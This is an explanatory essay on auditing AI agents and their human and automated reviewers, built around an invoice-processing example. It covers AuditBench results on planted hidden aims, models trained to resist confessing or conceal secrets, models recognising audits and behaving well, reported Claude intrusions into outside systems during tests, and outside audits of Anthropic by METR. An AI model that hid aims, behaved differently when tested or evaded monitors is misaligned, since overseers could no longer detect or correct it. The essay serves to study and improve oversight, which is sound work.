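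In AuditBench, five tools that use a model's internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On models with the stricter training against confessing, the tools lowered it by nearly four percentage points on average, and auditors don't know in advance which kind of model they have. Results also varied widely between behaviours. In the easiest group, chat alone revealed a model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs, and in 14 when the auditing agent could also use Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

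Natural language autoencoders, which pair a verbalizer with a reconstructor, are easier to use because anyone can read their output. Dubach reports that auditing agents using them won 12–15% of auditing games, four to five times as often as agents with the baseline tools. The agents could succeed even without the training data, which outside auditors often lack.

Readable sentences can still be wrong. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) cites Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own warning that nothing in the training forces the explanations to be faithful. A sentence could identify an activation exactly without telling the reader what it represents. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a direct test of this on a small model. When the researchers started the verbalizer off with implausible statements, 99.3% of its later statements were implausible too, yet the reconstructor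 recovered the activations almost as accurately as before.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar result. One system's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying the same activations. An auditor should therefore treat a sentence about a model's "belief" as a lead to check by other means. The paper also argues that reading a model's activations can work better than reading the transcript only when the activations contain something the input text doesn't, such as a secret learned in training.

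Auditors can look for such secrets by comparing a model with its earlier version. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment on models trained to conceal a secret word. Descriptions of how their activations differed from those of the original models revealed the word in most cases. The method could also detect, before the model produced any output, what further training had aimed at. It was worse than the best existing methods at detecting broader bad behaviour.

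In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies models' internal workings, announced that it would focus less on explaining neural networks completely and more on safety work that would be useful sooner. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that one reason for the change is that models' outputs and written reasoning may reveal fewer problems as the models become more capable. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read models' internal activity.

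OpenAI already uses probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring, followed by AI reviewers, deeper investigations and a human response (*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026). The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops, and that the limits of many are poorly understood.

### What a clean result is worth

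Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and an audit finds 70% of hidden aims with no false alarms. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 have a hidden aim. The audit finds 35 of them and misses 15. Those 15 pass, as do the 950 models without a hidden aim, so the chance that a model with a clean result has a hidden aim is 15/965, or about 1.6%.

In general, if *p* is the chance before the audit and *d* is the share of hidden aims that the audit finds, then

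chance after a clean result = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Both numbers make a large difference:

| Share of hidden aims the audit finds | If the chance was 5% before | If it was 20% before |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 3.9% | 16.3% |
| 58% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| 70% | 1.6% | 7.0% |
| 95% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

The 22% and 58% are roughly the success rates on AuditBench's hardest models and with its best tool, respectively. An audit as weak as the one in the top row should barely change anyone's beliefs.

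The catch rates come from planted aims, so nobody can say which row describes a real audit. Sheshadri and colleagues note that their narrow training alters a small part of a model in ways that can be easy to read, whereas a natural aim might be more diffuse. Taylor and colleagues point out a bias in the other direction. Their red team deliberately made its models hard to catch, whereas a model that underperforms because of its own reasoning might reveal this in its notes. On balance, planted aims are probably easier to find when the model hasn't been trained to resist an audit, but the evidence doesn't show how much easier.

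The catch rate falls further when models recognise that they are being tested. If half of the models with hidden aims recognised the audit and behaved well throughout, an audit that would otherwise find 70% of them would find only 35%, and the chance that a model has hidden aims after a clean result would be 3.3% instead of 1.6%. Repeating the audit wouldn't help much, because the second one would probably miss the same models. A different method, such as training the model on correct examples, is more likely to find the models that the first audit missed.

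False alarms reduce the reliability of a flag more than that of a clean result. If the audit also wrongly flagged 10% of harmless models, it would flag 95 of them along with the 35 real cases. Nearly three in four flagged models would be harmless, but the chance that a model with a clean result has a hidden aim would rise only to 1.7%. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate further before giving up a useful model.

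For the invoice company, 1.6% is the chance that every copy of the agent has the same hidden aim, not the share of its 10,000 monthly reports that are false. That aim might affect no invoices for a year and then hundreds in a week, so a clean audit is a poor reason to raise the payment limit or stop random inspections. The company also needs a new audit whenever the developer replaces the model.

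## Measuring whether human and automated reviewers catch anything

A clean result from an audit or a clerk is weak evidence if the reviewer would have missed the problem. Suppose a clerk checks 1,000 invoices chosen at random from the month's 10,000 and reports no problems. If 20 of the 10,000 are false, a clerk who never misses a false one has a 12% chance of finding nothing. A clerk who misses half of them has a 36% chance, and one who clicks "approve" without looking is certain to find nothing, but the manager would receive the same clean report from each.

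A company has to measure how often its reviewers catch false reports and how often they wrongly flag true ones. Human and AI reviewers both do worse than their managers tend to assume, especially when false reports are rare.

### The low-prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching for targets on a screen missed 7% of them when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

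False reports in the invoice example are rarer still, at 0.2%. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* gives the closest figures, from a baggage-screening game. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. These experiments didn't test invoice review, and a missing delivery note may be easier to notice than a knife in a suitcase. But radiologists and professional baggage screeners also miss rare items more often, so training doesn't remove the effect.

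*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to say one was present, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't consistently change. The shift was larger when people learned after every item whether they had been right, probably because nearly all of that feedback confirmed there was nothing to find. Small studies reported the biggest shifts, which may mean the published average is too high.

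### Automation bias

Clerks who review an AI agent's work are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. A clerk with this bias may accept a false match, or overlook a duplicate invoice because the agent didn't flag it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

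| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Other experiments found much smaller effects. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people identified an object before seeing an AI system's advice. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of cases, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. Committing to an answer first may have protected them, though the tasks differ too much to be sure. In a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), harm from adopting a wrong AI output occurred in 12 observations, or 0.2% of the total. That total includes the many observations in which the AI was right, so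 we can't use the figure to determine how often pathologists resisted a wrong output.

The design of the approval screen probably matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra effort. If approving a payment takes one click and refusing it takes a form, clerks have an incentive to agree with the agent.

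### What AI reviewers miss

An AI reviewer can check less when it is told that errors are rare. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had one check short briefs, each with nine figures, against company filings. When its instructions gave the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When they gave a tenth of that rate, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. This was a single model that had also been told the costs of checking and of errors, so other reviewers may react differently. Still, the result is a good reason not to tell an AI reviewer that the invoice agent is highly reliable.

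AI reviewers are also bad at noticing omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges pairs of medical notes, one complete and the other with a single planted error. The judges scored the flawed note lower in 79–94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50–63% when it was an omission. Random guessing would get 50%. Rewording the question and taking votes among judges didn't help much.

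Detection improved when the reviewer first listed the facts established in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. The better of two methods still flagged only 36.9% of notes with omissions, and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete ones. The invoice company should therefore ask its AI reviewer whether there is an order, a delivery note, a signature and a matching quantity, one at a time, instead of asking whether anything is wrong with the invoice.

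### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose the company buys a check that flags 90% of false reports and 2% of honest ones. Applied to all 10,000 reports, it flags 18 of the 20 false ones and about 200 of the 9,980 honest ones, so only 18 of its about 218 flags (8%) are correct.

In general, if *p* is the share of reports that are false, *c* the catch rate and *a* the false alarm rate, then

share of flags that are right = p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × a)

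| Check | False reports in 10,000 | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% | 20 | 18 | 200 | 8% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 2% | 20 | 20 | 200 | 9% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.2% | 20 | 18 | 20 | 47% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% | 2,000 | 1,800 | 160 | 92% |

Catching every false report barely raises the share of flags that are correct. That share rises much more when there are fewer false alarms or when more of the reports are false, so a vendor's figure for it means little without the rate of false reports in the vendor's test. For example, *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker that looked for mistakes in 60 published AI papers. People confirmed 263 of its 316 flags, or 83%, but those papers averaged more than four confirmed mistakes each. The same checker found only 60% of 90 mistakes that the researchers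 had planted.

A check can be worth using even if 11 out of 12 flags are false alarms. At five minutes each, staff can examine 218 flags in 18 hours, while examining every invoice would take 833 hours. They also find a false report in one of every 12 items they examine instead of one in 500, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect.

Clerks may get used to dismissing flags. If they recognise only 60% of the false reports they see, the company catches about 11 of the 20 instead of 18. A simulation of AI review for US food benefits, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), points to a related problem. Flagged cases received no ordinary review afterwards, so if a reviewer failed to correct an error, nobody checked the case again. The invoice company can avoid this by keeping dismissed flags in its random sample. The simulation also assumed that the AI cannot detect some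 types of error, so even a perfect catch rate on the other types did not reduce those errors.

### Seeded faults

The most direct way to measure a reviewer is to plant errors and count how many the reviewer finds. Airports do this every day with software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. Screeners who report the threat are told immediately that it was fictional. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum score must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

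*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport found 88% of the threat images projected into their X-ray scans. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 of these images, they judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The 88% may therefore overstate the share of real weapons the screeners would find.

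Seeded faults can also improve detection, because they make targets less rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for two rare letters and added 50 extra displays with a known target. The students found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. But when all 50 extra displays contained the same letter, the students got no better at finding the other one. Similarly, a company that plants only duplicate invoices may not help its clerks find other kinds of errors.

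Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment, reported in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, in which 290 people looked for cancerous cells. These cells made up 20% of the images that needed labels. When half of the practice images mixed in with them were cancerous, people missed fewer cancerous cells but wrongly flagged more healthy ones.

The company could add 50 seeded invoices to the 1,000 payments the clerk approves each month, which would mean about four hours' extra work. Someone outside the review team would make them by altering real invoices, using a mix of forged delivery notes, double billing and changed bank details. The payment program must recognise the seeded invoices and block any that the clerk approves. The company should tell clerks that it plants errors and, afterwards, which ones they missed, but it shouldn't congratulate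 them for every honest invoice they approve, given what Caruso and colleagues found about feedback.

If the clerk finds 22 of the 50, the catch rate is 44%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. If the same clerk finds one false report that wasn't planted during the month, the best guess is that there were two or three in total. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI system's ratings of teaching videos also caught 44% of planted errors, and they raised false alarms on 10% of the correct ratings.

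Good seeds are hard to make. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a medical note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks, mostly because the fact remained somewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. Seeds also tend to be errors that somebody in the company has thought of, whereas a deceptive agent's lies survive only if reviewers miss them, so the measured catch rate is best read as an upper limit.

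Few rules require any of this, but ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information. It also asks organisations to log when and why reviewers override the system. A year without overrides would suggest that a clerk isn't reading the agent's output, since the agent is unlikely to have made no mistakes in that time.

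### Estimating what two reviewers missed

The company can also estimate missed cases without planting anything, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose two clerks separately check all 1,500 invoices without scanned deliveries. One finds 12 false reports and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second clerk found half of the first clerk's 12, which suggests a catch rate of 50%. If the second clerk's 10 are also half of the total, then

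estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together, the clerks found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, so about four are still missing. The estimated total of 20 is rough because the numbers are so small. One more match between the clerks would lower it to 17, and one fewer would raise it to 24.

The estimate is also likely to be too low, because the method assumes that the clerks' misses are independent. Suppose there were really 30 false reports. The clerks would then have caught 40% and 33% of them, and if their misses were independent, they would have had about four in common. They had six because both found the obvious ones. In a worse case, there are 40 false reports, and 20 of them involve invoices forged so well that neither clerk could spot them. The clerks' results would be the same in that case.

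Epping and colleagues argue that rarity pushes people's errors in the same direction. They reanalysed an earlier experiment in which only 10% of images showed a cancerous cell. The average person missed 51% of those cells, and a majority vote of seven people missed even more. So the company should treat its estimate of 20 as a minimum. The estimate could instead be too high if the clerks specialise, say one in quantities and the other in bank details, because they will then have few finds in common.

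Seeded faults give a partial check on the assumption that reviewers miss faults independently. If two reviewers each miss 25 of 50 seeded faults, and their misses are independent, about 12 or 13 faults should be missed by both. If both miss the same 20, they tend to miss the same kinds of faults.

### Laux's principles for distrusting overseers

Measurement will show that some reviewers are poor, and the company must then decide how to organise them. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) starts from the view that human overseers are fallible and may have bad incentives. Laux borrows a remedy from democratic theory, which holds that people can reasonably trust institutions built on distrust, with elections, courts and separated powers.

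Laux divides overseers by when they act. First-degree overseers, such as a clerk who approves payments above $5,000, can change a decision before it is made. Second-degree overseers, such as auditors who read the logs, can only correct it afterwards. Real first-degree oversight requires more than a formal position. The ICO describes a hiring manager who rejects job applicants with a click because of a low automated score, and doesn't regard this as meaningful human involvement.

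The six principles apply mainly to public bodies, but each one translates into something a company can do:

| Principle | What it asks of the invoice company | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Write down why it uses the agent, and show by testing that the reviewers can catch false reports | Time, and some goals, such as fairness, have no agreed test |
| Periodical mandates | Replace whoever audits the agent's work after a fixed term | Experience |
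| Collective decisions | Have several people decide the most important cases | Staff time, and groups can amplify a shared error |
| Limited competence of institutions | Keep auditors from approving payments, and let a second, equally skilled team check them | A second team |
| Justiciability and accountability | Let suppliers appeal a refusal to someone new, and hold negligent reviewers responsible | Records detailed enough to settle an appeal |
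| Transparency | Disclose who reviews what, with what AI help, and how well they score | Embarrassment, and care not to reveal the seeds |

Laux points out that two people are almost always too few to gain much from pooling their judgment, and recommends adding a third. Having two people still helps guard against corruption, since a dishonest supplier has to bribe both.

Laux's argument is theoretical, and Laux didn't test the principles in any workplace. Laux expects all of them to improve overseers' incentives but is less sure about competence, which rotation could even reduce. That seems right, since a clerk can be transparent and accountable and still miss four false reports in five. The testing under the first principle should therefore come before the other principles.

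### Workload, rotation and authority to stop the agent

At five minutes each, the clerk's approvals take about four hours a day. If the manager doubles the quota because the agent has sped up, the clerk has to work all day or look at each payment for half as long. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of the same pressure in AI research, where people who have to review a lot of AI output quickly are less likely to catch mistakes.

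Long hours of finding nothing are a problem even without a quota. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attributed most missed targets to drifting attention. If they are right, breaks and a change of task should help. The company can check whether its clerks have this problem by comparing their scores on seeded invoices early and late in a shift, though it will need several months of results to detect any difference.

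Rotating clerks between suppliers, or between reviewing and other work, also makes it harder for a clerk to come to trust the agent out of habit or to cover for a friend. But rotation can lose what a clerk has learned over years of dealing with a supplier, such as what its delivery notes look like. Rotating one clerk at a time, with a few weeks' overlap, keeps some of that knowledge.

Noticing problems doesn't help if reviewers do nothing about them. The experts in *EduPanel* changed their own ratings in only 21% of cases where the AI's rating was a planted error, hardly more than the 17% where it was correct. The draft of the EU's AI Act that Laux analysed requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to override or interrupt those systems, but a clerk who needs a manager's permission, or who gets blamed for a backlog, will hesitate to do so.

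The invoice company can let any clerk stop the agent because a mistaken stop does little harm. At 14 invoices an hour, a two-hour stop delays about 28 payments, most of which aren't due for weeks. The choice is harder where stopping is itself dangerous. Laux notes that some aircraft makers let the automated system overrule the pilot, while others give the pilot the final say. The invoice company can test whether clerks can and will stop the agent in practice by planting a run of obviously false payments and timing how long it takes somebody to stop it.

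## Appointing, paying and giving access to outside auditors

The invoice company can measure how many false reports its reviewers catch. A bank that lends to the company has only the company's word for the result, so it may ask for an outside audit. If the manager who promised savings from the agent picks the audit firm, the firm knows that an unfavorable report could lose it next year's contract. It can avoid writing one without lying, by drawing a smaller sample, accepting a weak explanation for a missing delivery note, or describing a serious fault as a minor one.

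Auditors have a conflict of interest whenever the party they audit chooses and pays them. Some of the best evidence on how to reduce this conflict comes from audits of factory chimney emissions in India.

### Factory audits in Gujarat

The state of Gujarat required many polluting plants to have private auditors measure their emissions each year. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid the bill. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator on 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the rules changed:

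- The regulator assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, whatever the audit found.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust). The researchers' own measurements put the figure at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

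Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a plant from the 50th percentile to the 42nd. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator rarely punished any violations except extreme ones.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement can't have come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. But the experiment introduced the changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment, central payment or repeat checks would achieve alone. A company that adopts only the fixed fee would have no reason to expect the full 80%.

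The invoice company could adopt most of these measures. Its bank could keep a list of qualified firms, choose one at random and pay it from a charge added to the loan. If the auditor examines 200 invoices at five minutes each, the audit takes about 17 hours, and having a second firm recheck 40 of them adds just over three hours. The company could no longer keep an auditor who knows its business, and the new one may need a few days to learn how the warehouse records deliveries.

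Repeat checks worked in Gujarat partly because a second engineer could take readings from the same chimney. A second firm auditing invoices can likewise check the same delivery notes. But the conclusion that an AI model poses little risk of catastrophe is a judgement, and two honest auditors could disagree about it.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits also differ in how much the auditors must take on trust. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The levels range from an audit of one system over a limited period to continuous checking that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditors.

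| Level | What auditors examine | What they take on trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly particular systems, over a limited period | Much of what the company tells them | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Less of what the company tells them | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
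| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Few of the company's claims | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same range, checked continuously | Nothing that would let the company hide something important | Not yet feasible |

In an invoice audit at the lowest level, the auditor might take the agent's log from the company and check a sample of its entries. At the second level, the auditor would also get the warehouse's records and interview clerks without their manager present. To reach the top level, the auditor would have to rule out a second set of books. Attestation could show which program wrote the log, but the auditor would still need a way to find payments that the company never logged.

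AAL-4 rules out only deception by the company that is "materially significant", meaning large enough to matter to the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues include the behaviour of AI systems among the risks that auditors examine, alongside misuse, theft of models or data, and wider social harm. They want auditors to look at the whole company because a model can cause harm inside it even if no customer uses the model.

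Outside auditors' methods include examining a model's internals and training, the company's allocation of computing power, and its records of safety decisions, as well as interviewing staff. A few auditors could read secrets too sensitive to hand over on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. The auditors, not the company, should choose what to measure.

Even a long audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse when those conditions change. They would combine periodic deep audits of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, with reviews after a new release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. The invoice company's certificate could name the model version and the $5,000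 payment limit, and expire automatically if either changes.

### When AI systems prepare the evidence

An honest company can still give its auditors false documents if an AI system wrote them. The finance director, for example, might pass on the agent's figure of 99%. Even if auditors ruled out deception by the company's staff, they would still need to find out which documents came from AI systems and check those against records from another source.

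An AI system can leave gaps in what auditors receive even without deceiving anyone. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests. An AI-run search of about 141,000 transcripts led the company to three incidents. In August, while assembling material for METR, staff noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident.

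Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents again and nothing else as serious. Finding known incidents is a useful test of a search, but four is a small sample. A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The people who designed this search also already knew what the four looked like.

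The missing transcripts were discovered because someone had to collect them for an outsider. Auditors can also define the full set of records themselves, because sampling the files they receive won't show that a batch is missing.

AI systems also help to analyse the evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a review by Claude of the company's own assessment of the risk from misaligned models. Auditors may use the same tools. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic gave METR free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. If METR used Claude for that analysis, it relied on the same AI system as the company it was assessing.

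Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise information too sensitive to share with auditors directly. This would protect secrets, but the auditors would then depend on the summariser's honesty. They should at least be able to choose the model that writes the summary and check some of its summaries against the originals.

### What METR could see and what it could publish

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, which set out the company's case that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In May, METR (2026) published its review of the February report's argument that the risk from models automating research and development was very low. METR objected that a staff survey used as part of the evidence had a small sample and answer options that were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion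 on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

METR's two later rounds of work show how much the terms of access can vary:

| | October 2026 review | November 2026 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the risk from misaligned models low? | Is AI speeding up Anthropic's research? |
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal risk report alone | Internal data, about 15 interviews and the private risk report |
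| Effort | "Relatively lightweight" | About two and a half full-time staff over 11 weeks |
| Anthropic's rights | To veto publication or redact anything | To redact any non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested. The reviewers also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were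 one.

Five days before that review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its results. Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed their terms earlier and didn't have this access.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more evidence. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

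In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The access mattered because Anthropic's public and private reports gave different impressions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In public, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public statement may have been Anthropic's honest best guess, and 1.97 is less than two, but few readers would have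 guessed how close it was. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

Readers couldn't check METR's own reasoning in the same way. Anthropic said its redactions were aimed at confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Such a right is worth having in any audit contract, because without it readers can't tell whether the most damaging findings have been removed from a report.

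The October review had no redactions, but an auditor who sees only a company's report has little confidential information to reveal. Counting redactions is therefore a poor way to compare audits unless the reader also knows what the auditors saw.

More access can uncover faults that no report would mention. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found new vulnerabilities. That access also makes an auditor a more attractive target for attackers. Earlier in the year, thieves stole one of METR's keys for using public models, and attackers later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a developer will want to know how well its auditors protect secrets before giving them access.

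### Objections to METR's independence

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that evaluators such as METR work inside AI companies, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that the comparison fails because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, while a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

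Gyges also objects to METR's closeness to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The rules for financial auditors would probably exclude people with such ties. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens, which those companies sell. Some of its money came through a RAND programme financed by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof. METR is also small, with about 35 employees compared with Anthropic's thousands.

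Gyges wrote before METR's October and November reports, which provide some contrary evidence. A captured auditor would be unlikely to call its host's evidence "far from adequate" or report that the host's public statements understated the facts. The November estimate itself is weaker evidence of independence because, as Chan and Huamani report, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and investors might welcome the news that its models were improving twice as fast.

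METR also has other sources of income. In August, it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it takes no payment for its assessments, and it has evaluated some models, such as DeepSeek's, without the developer's involvement. A developer can't stop METR from testing a model that anyone can use, but it can deny access to internal models and data, which provided the most important evidence in November.

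The staffing objection is harder to answer. Two and a half people for 11 weeks is about 27 person-weeks of work, enough to study one question but not to keep watch over a company. More money may help, though METR would have to hire from a small group of specialists, many of whom have friends or former colleagues at the companies.

Independence from the company also doesn't protect an auditor from deception. After a review in 2025, METR acknowledged that its practices would not have withstood a developer trying to game them. An unpaid auditor with no friends at the company would face the same difficulty, because independence affects only what auditors are willing to report, and they need access to find it out in the first place.

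### Producing evidence before verifying claims

Auditors verify claims against standards. Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that neither the claims nor the standards are ready. Companies' statements about losing control of their models are too vague to prove or disprove, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Cotra wants outsiders to investigate open questions as scientists do and publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible.

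This would let rival companies copy safety methods that work, and give outside scientists enough information to help set standards. It would also let others judge the evaluators, because nobody can tell a rigorous investigation from a lenient one if the evaluator reports only a verdict.

Redactions like Anthropic's in November are an obstacle to Cotra's approach. Brundage and colleagues assume instead that many safety details should stay confidential and that experts have to interpret them. They propose giving the full report to the company's board, and sometimes to regulators, and publishing a shorter version. The public then has to trust the auditor's judgement, so the auditor's independence matters more than it would if the evidence were public and others could reach their own conclusions.

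The disagreement hardly arises for invoices, because the company can state that 99% of payments matched a delivery note and an auditor can test that number today. Cotra is probably right that a certificate of compliance covering broader questions about an AI developer would mean little now. But that is no reason to delay outside access, since METR found the gap between Anthropic's public and private estimates without any agreed standard for risk.

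### An auditor of auditors

Someone also has to check whether auditors do their work properly. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The government would approve the new body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want disclosure of auditors' financial relationships, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditing and the industry.

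Withdrawing accreditation changes what an auditor risks by lying. Suppose a firm has 30 clients who each pay $20,000, and an honest report would cost it one of them. If a false report can cost it only the same client, the firm has nothing to lose by lying. Now suppose the oversight body repeats 20% of audits and recognises 60% of the false reports it examines, so that it catches 12% overall. If a caught firm loses all its clients, the expected value of lying is

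0.88 × $20,000 − 0.12 × $580,000 = −$52,000

The $580,000 is the income from the other 29 clients. The threat of closure is less convincing when there are few auditors. If only three firms could audit an AI developer, the oversight body would hesitate to close one of them. Random assignment also achieves little when the list of auditors is very short.

The PCAOB's record is mixed. In 2023, its inspectors found that in about 46% of the audits they examined, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The PCAOB deliberately examines riskier audits, so the rate among all audits may be lower, but the problem persists after two decades of inspections.

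Companies can also corrupt inspections. Former employees of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board who had joined the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, and KPMG staff then revised some of the files. The US Securities and Exchange Commission fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. A body that inspects AI auditors would need to keep its selections secret and limit where its staff can work next, although those limits would make it harder to recruit people who understand the technology.

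### Voluntary promises and legal duties

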